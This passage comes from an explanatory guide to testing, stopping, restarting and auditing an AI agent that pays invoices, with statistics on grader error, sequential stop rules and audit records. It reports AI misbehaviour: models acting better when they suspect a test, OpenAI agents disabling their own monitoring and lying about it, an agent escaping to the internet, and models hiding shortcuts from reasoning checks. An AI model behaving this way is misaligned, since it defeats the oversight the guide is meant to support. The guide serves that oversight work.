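When failures are rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. A specificity of 0.97 would put the rate at zero, and 0.99 would put it at 2.5%. People would have to label about 750 acceptable emails to measure a specificity near 0.98 to within one percentage point. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely report AI graders' scores with no correction or confidence interval.

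The same paper shows that errors in measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity affect the result more as the denominator shrinks. The denominator for the grader above is 0.78, so an error of one percentage point in the specificity shifts the result by about 1.3 points. For a poor grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.65 each, the denominator is 0.30, and the same error shifts the result by more than three points.

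*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to the results of an AI classifier that sorted 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews into similar and dissimilar. On a labelled sample, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). If it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula would give a negative rate, which the researchers replaced with zero. With three mistakes in 94 pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals, and a company should do the same.

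For a rare and severe failure, an AI grader works better as a filter. People read everything it flags and dismiss the false alarms, so the only remaining errors are the failures it misses. If the grader catches 80% of failures, the company needs 373 clean runs instead of 299 to support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

Companies also need to know whether an audit of the grader covers right answers it rejected, wrong answers it accepted, or both. Kelly and colleagues had a second AI model review answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them possibly right. That audit could not reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted. For F1, wrongly accepting a run is the more serious mistake, so people should also read a sample of the runs that passed.

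### Consistency over repeated runs

If an agent handles each invoice correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. A supplier that sends eight invoices a month would therefore have roughly a one in seven chance of seeing an error each month, even though the error rate per invoice is only 2%.

Kelly and colleagues measured this effect on 18 models with 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. They ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One wrong answer in six gives a single-try score of 83% but a four-run score of 5/15, or 33%.

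The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer each of the four variants correctly four times, 16 answers in total, their average fell to 86%. It would have fallen to about 60% if the errors had been independent, but they clustered on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

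Running the agent twice and comparing the answers can expose intermittent errors, but if the agent misreads a certain invoice layout every time, both runs will produce the same wrong amount.

The details are discouraging for F3. Errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and many of these were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. When one of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon, reasoned longer, it improved from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. Paying for more reasoning may therefore do little for smudged scans. The researchers selected questions that some model had already answered wrongly, so the error rates do not carry over to ordinary invoices. Individual people were also right only 91% of the time on the final questions.

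Rabanser and colleagues scored agents' consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for every model, including the newest, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. A task also scores 1 if all five runs fail, so a company that used this measure for a pass mark would need a minimum success rate as well.

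They also made tools fail at random and found that most models coped well. This offers limited reassurance about F2, because retrying after a timeout counts as coping well but can also make the agent pay twice. A general robustness score would show F2 only if the grader checked for a second payment.

### Test inputs that differ from real ones

All these calculations describe the test cases, and real invoices may differ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why test results can fail to predict behaviour in use. The tests may not cover enough situations, the inputs may be unrepresentative, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

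To address this, OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from the same starting point. The conversations have to be recent because, according to OpenAI, people's use of AI has changed so much in a few years that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures or failure rates as current ones. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools.

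The invoice company could do something similar by running last month's invoices through the new version in the sandbox and comparing the payments it schedules with those the company made. The sandbox needs working copies of the purchasing and payment software, because replaying the old tool responses would fail as soon as the new version took an action that had no recorded response.

Replayed invoices would make F3's results more realistic and would probably reveal supplier habits that no tester had thought of. They would contain few forgeries or timeouts, so the company still needs the constructed cases for F1 and F2. It should report results from replayed invoices and constructed cases separately.

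### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often notice that they might be in a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute cited in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

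A model may notice a test without changing its behaviour. The blogger cheema (2026) makes this distinction in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much, or in which direction, Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

Models may behave better when they suspect a test, as peralice found with Fable 5.2. In a single task, adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

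Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for models that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the true objective or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions. The finding may still be compatible with peralice's result, because a line about measuring agent behaviour comes close to stating the objective.

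The invoice company can measure the effect on its own agent by running the F1 check on two similar sets of forgeries, one with an added line saying that the company is testing how the agent handles fraud. If the agent refers nearly all the forgeries in both sets, suspecting a test probably makes little difference here. If it does much better with the added line, the company should assume that its ordinary results are also too good, to the extent that the agent guesses the purpose of the test without being told. Realistic layouts will not hide a test if the supplier is called "Test Ltd" or all the invoices arrive within the same minute.

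Once the agent is live, clerks can audit a random sample of real invoices and compare the error rate with the test error rate. This works for F3, which is common enough to show up in a sample, but not for F1. For the severe failures, the company has to rely on the payment software, which refuses an unconfirmed account even if the model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly combines fixed tests with monitoring of models in use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

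### What to rerun after a change

For the invoice company, the rule from Pan and colleagues that a change calls for retesting whatever it affects might look like this:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version | All four checks, the limit on referrals, and the measurement of any AI grader's mistakes |
| New wording in the agent's prompt | All four checks and the limit on referrals |
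| New payment software or settings | F2, and the tests of every block in that software |
| New scanning program | F3, and F4 on poor scans |
| New tool or permission | The workflow map and worksheet first, then checks for any failures they add |
| New AI grader, or new instructions for it | The measurement of its mistakes, then the grading of stored traces; the agent need not run again |
| New language, region or invoice layout | F1 and F3, with new cases of that kind |
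| No known change | A sample from every check, at fixed intervals |

A change of wording justifies rerunning everything. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in different words and found that the success of many models depended on the phrasing. Engineers who add a sentence about credit notes can't be sure that it won't change how the workflow handles bank details.

A new model needs a full rerun of the validation checks, even if it is better on average. In the consistency test by Kelly and colleagues, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, below the 85.8% scored by the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon.

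The AI grader's mistakes need measuring again when the model it grades changes, because they depend partly on that model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one set of these measurements for two models can bias the comparison between them. For example, if the new model writes more persuasive emails, the grader may miss more of the bad ones, and the company would wrongly conclude that the emails had improved.

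Some changes happen without any decision by the company. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had retired it and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before they ran their evaluation. A company whose requests were redirected this way could believe it was still using the model it had tested. It should record the exact model version with every run, ask the vendor for notice of retirements, and test the successor while the old model is still available. If the vendor gives too little notice, the company can lower the live agent's payment limits until the reruns are complete.

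Test cases also become less useful with reuse. Engineers who see a failed case will adjust the prompt until it passes, and after a few rounds the agent may handle those 299 forgeries and little else. Vudathala warns of a more direct leak, in which the agent receives information that reveals the expected answer. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. The invoice company could likewise give its engineers 60 forgeries to work with, keep a separate set of 299 for the formal check, and replace any case in that set that the engineers have seen.

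## Setting stop rules and conditions for restarting

An agent that passed every check can still go wrong next month. The staff on duty will then have little time to argue about how many double payments are too many, who may switch off the agent, and what happens to invoices due tomorrow. A stop rule settles these questions in advance. It has six parts:

- Signal: what a person or program measures.
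- Threshold: the value at which the company acts.
- Action: what the company halts or restricts.
- Trigger: the person or program that carries out the action.
- Safe state: the condition in which the stopped workflow does no further harm.
- Restart condition: what must be true before the agent resumes.

A safe state is harder to define for invoices than for a machine, which is usually safe once it is off. If the company switches off the agent, the payment software will still send every scheduled payment on its due date, including any to a criminal's account. Holding all payments isn't safe either, because a small cleaning firm may need its $2,500 to pay wages. In a reasonable safe state, the company holds suspect payments, lets the others go out, and has clerks handle urgent invoices by hand.

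### A rule for each of the four failures

A company can stop an agent after a single event, when the failure rate is too high, when spending or volume reaches a cap, or when monitoring stops working. One critical failure is enough reason to stop the agent. Marginal failures usually call for a rate or a cap, because stopping after each one would keep the workflow stopped most of the time.

These are invented rules for the invoice agent:

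| | F1: changed bank details | F2: double payment | F3: misread amount | F4: match never made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of stop | Single event | Cap | Rate | Monitoring failure, plus a single event |
| Signal | An account number changes with no recorded call, or a supplier misses a payment that the bank shows as sent | Two equal payments to one supplier on the same day | Wrong amounts among 50 random invoices that a clerk audits each day | The payment software's look-ups in the purchasing system |
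| Threshold | One case | Five pairs in a day | A score of 2.89 in the sequential test described below | No answer for 10 minutes, or one scheduled payment without a match |
| Action | Hold payments to all accounts changed in the last 90 days, and block the agent from editing supplier records | Refuse new payments from the agent, and hold the second payment of each pair | Send every scanned invoice to a clerk | Hold every payment without a confirmed match |
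| Trigger | The payment software or any clerk | The payment software | The program that keeps the score | The payment software |
| Safe state | Payments to unchanged accounts continue | Clerks schedule urgent payments | The agent handles only invoices that arrive as data files | The agent reads invoices, and clerks match and pay urgent ones |
| Restart condition | A clerk has reconfirmed every changed account by telephone, and the company knows how the change got through | A clerk has compared the held payments with the invoices, and the agent passes the F2 check again | The agent passes the F3 check on new scans | The look-ups work, and the software has repeated them for every held payment |

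The cap for F2 is based on the loss the company is willing to bear. Five double payments of average size cost $12,500, compared with $100,000 for the batch of 40 in the severity rating. A cap on total spending would hardly help, because the 40 extra payments would add only 4% to the about $2.5 million the company pays on a working day.

The single-event threshold for F4 applies to scheduled payments, not to the agent's false reports. An agent that passed its 2,995 test runs could still report up to 20 false matches a month, and stopping for each would halt the workflow almost every working day. The company can record a false match as a near miss if the payment software refuses the payment, but it needs to stop the workflow if the payment gets past the software.

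The workflow should also stop when its monitor fails, because a broken monitor reports no failures, just like a working monitor on a healthy workflow. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI disclosed in October that some agents had switched off the system that watched them. The company can set the payment software to accept instructions only if the monitor has sent it a signal in the last few minutes, from an account that the agent can't use. A monitor could still send that signal while missing every failure, so somebody can test it by planting a known wrong amount in the daily audit and checking whether it appears in the results.

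### Why repeated looks mislead

A rate stop requires someone to decide whether the failures so far are bad luck or a real problem. When nothing is wrong, a conventional statistical test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. That figure holds only if the company looks at the data once, after a number of runs it set in advance.

Live monitoring tests the data repeatedly as they build up, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company applies the same 5% test at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, according to *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969). With 20 tests, it is about 25%. Five tests on separate data sets would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The figure for live monitoring is lower because the five tests share much of their data, so their false alarms overlap.

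Checking the figures repeatedly can also bias the decision in the agent's favour, as when an engineer reruns them every morning and declares the problem solved on the first good day.

Clinical trials have the same difficulty. Doctors don't want to keep giving patients an inferior treatment, but if they stop at the first striking result they will often be wrong. Trial planners therefore fix the number of looks and a stricter threshold for each before the first patient enrols. The thresholds below are p-values, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equally good. Both sets keep the total false-alarm rate at 5% over five looks:

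| Look | Pocock's boundary (1977) | O'Brien and Fleming's boundary (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's, which makes stopping very hard at first but uses nearly the same threshold as an ordinary test at the last look. A later method by Lan and DeMets lets a committee change when it looks at the data by setting how much of the 5% false-positive risk it may use as data accumulate.

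An independent committee usually reviews the interim results, which the trial's doctors and sponsor do not see, and recommends whether to continue the trial. The invoice company could similarly have a clerk run the audit without involving the engineers who want to restart the agent.

### Wald's sequential test

Five looks at the results are too few for a workflow that handles 1,000 invoices a day. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for inspecting military supplies that allows a look after every item. To use it, the company chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one, and how often it will tolerate stopping a workflow that is acceptable or continuing one that isn't.

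For F3, suppose 0.1% is acceptable and 0.5% is not, counting wrong amounts before the match can catch them. The company accepts a 5% chance of stopping a good agent (a false stop) and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one (a missed stop). It keeps a running score, which starts at zero and measures how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good rate does:

- A failure is five times as probable at 0.5% as at 0.1%, so each failure adds ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609.
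- A clean run is slightly less probable at the bad rate, so each one adds ln(0.995/0.999), which subtracts about 0.004.
- The company stops the agent at ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, when the results are 18 times as probable at the bad rate.
- It accepts the agent at ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, when they are 9.5 times as probable at the good rate.

One failure is never enough to stop the agent, because 1.609 is below 2.89. Two failures add up to 3.219, so they stop it only if there have been few clean runs:

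| Failures so far | Stop if clean runs are no more than | Accept when clean runs reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot stop | 562 |
| 1 | Cannot stop | 963 |
| 2 | 81 | 1,364 |
| 3 | 483 | 1,765 |
| 4 | 884 | 2,166 |

While the score is between the two limits, the company keeps the agent running and keeps counting. The test needs about 870 runs on average if the true failure rate is 0.1% and about 720 if it is 0.5%. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 1,340. The actual chance of a false stop is about 3%, lower than the planned 5%, because the failure that triggers the stop usually raises the score well above 2.89.

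After accepting the agent, the company resets the score to zero and starts another round, and each round could end in a false stop. If the company checked all 20,000 invoices a month, it would complete about 23 rounds a month and wrongly stop a good agent about eight times a year. If it audited 50 invoices a day, it would wrongly stop a good agent about once every two and a half years. But with the smaller sample, it would need about 14 working days on average to reach a decision on a bad agent, and the agent would misread about 70 amounts in that time.

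An agent may also start failing more often in the middle of a round, after many clean runs have pushed the score far below zero. New failures must then bring the score back up to zero before they can count toward stopping the agent. The cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, avoids this delay by never letting the score fall below zero. It has no threshold for accepting the agent, only one for raising an alarm, which the company sets according to how often it can tolerate a false alarm.

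Wald's test assumes independent runs. If one supplier sends a bundle of smudged scans, two misread amounts in a row may be due more to the scans than to the agent. Random sampling spreads such bundles out, but a clerk should still look at the failures before drawing conclusions. The failure rate at the moment of stopping, such as 3.8% after two failures and 50 clean runs, is also a poor estimate of the true rate, because the company stopped the agent after an unusually bad stretch.

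For F1, the company cannot wait for a second fraud to move the score past the limit. Wald's test is suitable only for failures minor enough that the company can tolerate more than one before stopping the workflow.

### Human approval as a gate

An approval gate, such as the clerk's telephone call for F1, stops a single action until a person allows it. The gate works only if the clerk pays attention, and people pay less attention when they see the same request all day and nearly always approve it.

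Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its programming agent approved 93% of requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

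Psychology offers better evidence that people miss rare problems. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Approving invoices is a different task, but a clerk who has seen no forgery for months may miss one for the same reason.

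The company can keep the gate effective by using it rarely. Suppose ten of the 600 requests the company receives each year to change bank details are forged. A clerk who reviews only these requests will see one forgery in every 60. If clerks instead reviewed all 240,000 payments a year, and ten of those went to criminals, they would see only one such payment in every 24,000.

The approval request should show the clerk the old and new account numbers and the telephone number from the company's own files, not only the agent's summary. The approval should cover only the new account number shown, so any later change needs another approval. If nobody answers, the request should expire without taking effect.

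The company should test its clerks as well as the agent, because Microsoft's red team often got past approval steps. It could plant five forged requests a month. If the forgeries were realistic and the clerks caught all 60 in a year, their true miss rate would probably be below 5%.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Utah uses approval gates to introduce a medical AI gradually. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

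After 100 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. The bound at 100 matters more, because from the 101st patient onwards a doctor finds an error only after the AI has issued the prescription. A bound of 3% may be acceptable for skin creams, especially with a short list that rules out the most dangerous drugs, but it would be far too weak for most prescriptions.

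The weekly sample will probably miss uncommon errors unless it is large. If the AI makes a mistake in 1% of cases, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including at least one.

An earlier Utah pilot with the company Doctronic covers prescription renewals that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes as routine and guideline-based. Accounts of its review stages differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that they review the first 250 renewals of each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%.

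If only ten of 250 clean cases involve a certain class of drug, the bound for that class is about 26%. With 250 clean cases in each class, the bound for each is about 1.2%. The invoice company should likewise count clean cases separately for scans, data files and foreign invoices.

Counting cases isn't enough for the invoice agent, which would process its first 300 invoices before lunch. A payment to a criminal comes to light only when the supplier complains, perhaps a month or more later. The company could use these invented stages:

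| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule payments that a clerk approves one by one | After 300 clean invoices of each type |
| 2 | Schedule payments up to $5,000 alone, while a clerk reviews each one before its due date | After two months without a critical failure |
| 3 | Schedule payments up to the fixed limit, with 50 audited invoices a day | Remains here unless a stop rule applies |

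The review in stage 2 is stronger than its medical counterpart because the clerk can still cancel the payment. The stages also let the company restrict the agent without stopping it completely. If the sequential test shows too many misread amounts, the company can move the agent back to stage 1 for scans and keep it in stage 3 for everything else.

### Stopping halfway through an invoice

At 1,000 invoices a day, a stop will almost always interrupt some of them. What a clerk has to do depends on how far the agent got:

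| The agent stopped after | What it left behind | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | Nothing | Puts the invoice back in the queue |
| Matching it | An order that shows as billed, with no payment | Finishes the invoice by hand or reopens the order |
| Editing the supplier's record | A new account number | Telephones the supplier before any payment |
| Sending a payment instruction, before the reply | Possibly a scheduled payment | Checks the payment software before anybody sends the instruction again |

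In the last row, the stop itself can cause F2. The agent never received confirmation of the payment, so it will probably send the payment again when it restarts. A company that stops the agent while it is making double payments could create several more by restarting it too soon. The unique reference on each payment prevents this, but a clerk should still clear every uncertain payment before the agent resumes.

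The company can let the agent finish harmless steps such as reading, but it should cut off edits and payments immediately. The simplest way is to disable the agent's logins to the systems where it makes them. A written instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it.

A clerk reversing a faulty run usually undoes the last action first. The clerk cancels the payment, restores the old account number and then reopens the purchase order. If the clerk reopened the order first, another invoice could match it while the faulty payment was still pending. Before restoring the old account number, the clerk has to check the record's history, because that number is wrong if the supplier has really changed banks in the meantime.

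The agent shouldn't carry out these reversals itself. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. For example, an agent that mistakes an invoice's only payment for a duplicate might cancel it.

### Who may stop the agent, and the cost of false stops

Any clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. If the clerk needs the finance director's permission and the director is on a flight, the clerk can't stop the agent for several hours. The company should also agree not to blame people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, or clerks will wait until they are certain that something is wrong.

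The people with this authority need to know about the agent before it starts work. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that early results of Utah's prescription-renewal pilot were favourable, but the clinicians in charge of medical licensing said the program had blindsided them.

False stops have a price. Suppose a full stop costs $10,000 in overtime and late fees. It is worthwhile if

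chance that the alarm is real × loss that the stop would prevent > cost of the stop.

For F1, with a loss of $400,000, the company should stop if the chance of a real fraud is above 2.5%. One supplier reporting a missing payment is enough, even if nine out of ten suppliers who do so have overlooked the payment. For F3, with a loss of $22,500, the chance would have to be above 44%. These figures assume that the stop prevents the whole loss. If half the money has already gone, both percentages double.

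A narrower stop disrupts less work and so needs less evidence. Saul (2026), who runs a team at AWS that helps customers respond to security incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and how much they would lose by doing nothing. The rule for F1 follows this approach by holding only payments to recently changed accounts, about 150 accounts at 600 changes a year.

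The company should keep a record of its false stops. If a landlord sends ten equal rent invoices on the same day each month, they make five pairs and trigger F2's cap every time, and somebody will eventually switch the cap off. It would be better to exempt that landlord by name and keep the cap for everybody else.

Companies also need to rehearse stops. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment in September. An alert went off within about 12 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run. The invoice company could run a drill in the sandbox every quarter and measure the time from the first alert until the payment software holds the last suspect payment.

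### Shutdown and restart in the US guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

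Practice 6 is to "Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity". Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment, the barriers that keep an agent within its permitted systems, before the agents resume. For the invoice agent, these barriers are mostly its logins, payment limits and the blocks in the payment software. Under practice 7, the company has to check that the barriers held and strengthen them, as well as fix the fault that caused the stop.

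NIST, NSA and CISA place much of the work for a shutdown under their practices on preparation. They recommend a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, software that enforces it automatically, and mechanisms that can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. They also recommend regular drills and criteria for scoring the severity of incidents and near misses. These recommendations come close to a set of stop rules, though the agencies leave the thresholds to each organisation.

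Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. The guidance recommends that executives, once informed of the risks, be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Johnson adds that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain an agent.

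Executive involvement suits a restart better than an emergency stop, which may not be able to wait for an executive. In the invoice company, any clerk can stop the agent, but only the finance director, who accepted the remaining risk in the first place, can restart it. Before deciding, the director should have:

- the cause of the failure, or a plain statement that nobody found it
- a list of interrupted invoices, with each one finished or reversed
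- the results of the relevant validation check on new cases
- proof that the monitoring and the blocks in the payment software work
- the stage at which the agent will resume

For F4, the first item will often be a statement that nobody knows why the agent reports false matches. The director can still restart the agent if the payment software refuses every unmatched invoice, because that control doesn't depend on the cause. Without such a control, an unexplained critical failure is a good reason to leave matching to clerks.

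The company must also not restart an unchanged agent with its score reset to zero. Under the sequential test for F3, an agent with the unacceptable rate of 0.5% has about a 10% chance of being accepted in each round. If the company restarts it after every stop, the chance of acceptance within five rounds is 41%.

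## Testing whether outputs and tool actions can be audited

To decide whether to restart the stopped agent, the finance director needs a list of every invoice it touched. Someone has to compile that list from records, perhaps months later and without having seen the agent work. The company can test in advance whether such a person could establish, for any output or tool action, what the agent did, what information it used, which model version it ran on, whose authority it acted on, and what the result was.

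Many companies could not audit their agents' outputs and tool actions. Saul says AWS customers lack logs of prompts and responses, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions, and warns, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Practice 5 in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is to "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", and it belongs to the same stage as shutting an agent down. The invoice company should stop the payments first, then copy the agent's logs before anyone restarts or reinstalls its software.

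### What a record needs

| Question | Output, such as an email to a supplier | Tool action, such as a payment |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Full text, recipient and time | Tool, time, attempt number and every value sent, such as the amount and account |
| On what information? | Each document in the model's input, in the version the model read | The same, plus the state of the record before the action |
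| With which model version? | Exact model version, prompt version and settings | The same, plus the version of the tool |
| On whose authority? | The reviewer, or the rule that allowed sending without review | The login, the permission and its limit, and any approval with the values it covered |
| With what result? | Delivery, and any later correction | The tool's reply, the state afterwards and any reversal |

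Here is an invented record for one payment. The last column shows which system or program wrote each entry.

| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Logging program |
| Action | Schedule payment, attempt 2 (attempt 1 had no reply by 10:41:37) | Agent's software |
| Values sent | Supplier 3071, $2,480, account ending 4417, due 19 November, reference 88213-P | Payment software |
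| Information | Scan of invoice 88213, fingerprint 9c41…e7; purchase order 40557, version 3; supplier record 3071, version 6 | Document store, purchasing system and supplier records system |
| Model and set-up | Model 7.1, release of 2 October; prompt version 14; payment tool version 3.2 | Agent's software |
| Login | The agent's own account | Payment software |
| Authority | Payments up to $5,000, approved by the finance director on 2 November; account confirmed by telephone on 3 September | Permissions register and supplier records system |
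| Result | No new payment, because the reference already belonged to payment 550912, scheduled at 10:41:08 | Payment software |
| Later events | Payment 550912 left the company's account on 19 November | Bank |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so an auditor can confirm that the scan in the archive is the one the agent read.

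This record shows how F2, the double payment, was prevented. The agent retried after a timeout, and the payment software recognised the reference. If the log contained only successful actions, it would omit the second attempt, and nobody would learn how often the agent retries. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A record of only the final email would omit most of these steps.

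Audit records can easily omit the values sent in a tool action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and found that its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A payment record without the account number would be useless for investigating F1, the changed bank details.

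### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

In F4 the agent reports a match it never made, so a log compiled from its reports would repeat the error. Agents can also misreport what they did to a safeguard. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring program and then falsely told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

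A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a record of its outputs and tool actions. Suppose a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them, and an auditor who searched the reasoning for admissions would wrongly conclude that it was taking fewer.

Even the trace comes from the agent's side, because the harness, the software that calls tools on the model's behalf, writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 frameworks that developers use to build agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness refused them and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. Every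 entry in those records was true, but nothing in them showed that calls were missing.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and mixed them with the originals. The best AI reader noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Twenty people, voting in groups of three, noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

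A second record, which the harness could not change, worked much better. It covered the traffic between harness and model, and the processes and file changes on the computer. By checking each record against the other, the researchers found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The runs were programming tasks of seven minutes or less, so the rates may not hold for invoices. But the invoice company already has second records for most actions in its purchasing system, payment software and bank statements.

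### Comparing the log with the systems of record

The audit test first checks whether the records are complete, because a case can't be fully rebuilt from partial records. The company takes actions from the systems of record and looks for their log entries, which reveals unlogged actions that sampling only from the log would miss. It then takes log entries and looks for the corresponding actions, which reveals entries for actions that never happened, such as the false matches of F4.

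| Tool action | Where to draw it from |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice | The document store's access log |
| Match it to a purchase order | The purchasing system's history |
| Edit the supplier's record | The change history of the supplier records |
| Schedule the payment | The payment software, and later the bank statement |

An auditor needs a record's history to check edits to it. If the agent replaced an account number, paid into the new account and then restored the old number, the current record would look untouched. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, found that the final state of a system showed only about 60% of what agents had done, in sessions where later tasks often corrected or reversed earlier ones.

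Suppose the company checks 299 of the month's 80,000 tool actions and finds a log entry for each. By the formula used for the validation checks, up to 1% of the month's actions, or 800, could still be missing from the log. If the company checks 2,995 actions and finds an entry for each, that upper limit falls to 80.

Random sampling is also a poor way to check rare actions. The company changes about 50 suppliers' bank details a month, and a random sample of 299 actions has only a 17% chance of including any of those changes, so it is better to check all 50. The company can also check all 20,000 payments, since a program can compare two lists of payment references in seconds. Sampling is better kept for comparisons that a person has to make, such as whether the logged invoice is the one behind the payment.

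The comparison needs an exact reference that appears in both records. Matching by supplier, date and amount could pair the wrong entries when a landlord sends ten equal invoices. Theodoro simulated lost log entries and calculated a 95% interval for the true number of actions. With exact references, the interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When Theodoro matched entries by what the action did, that rate fell to 89% for office tasks and 40% for computer administration.

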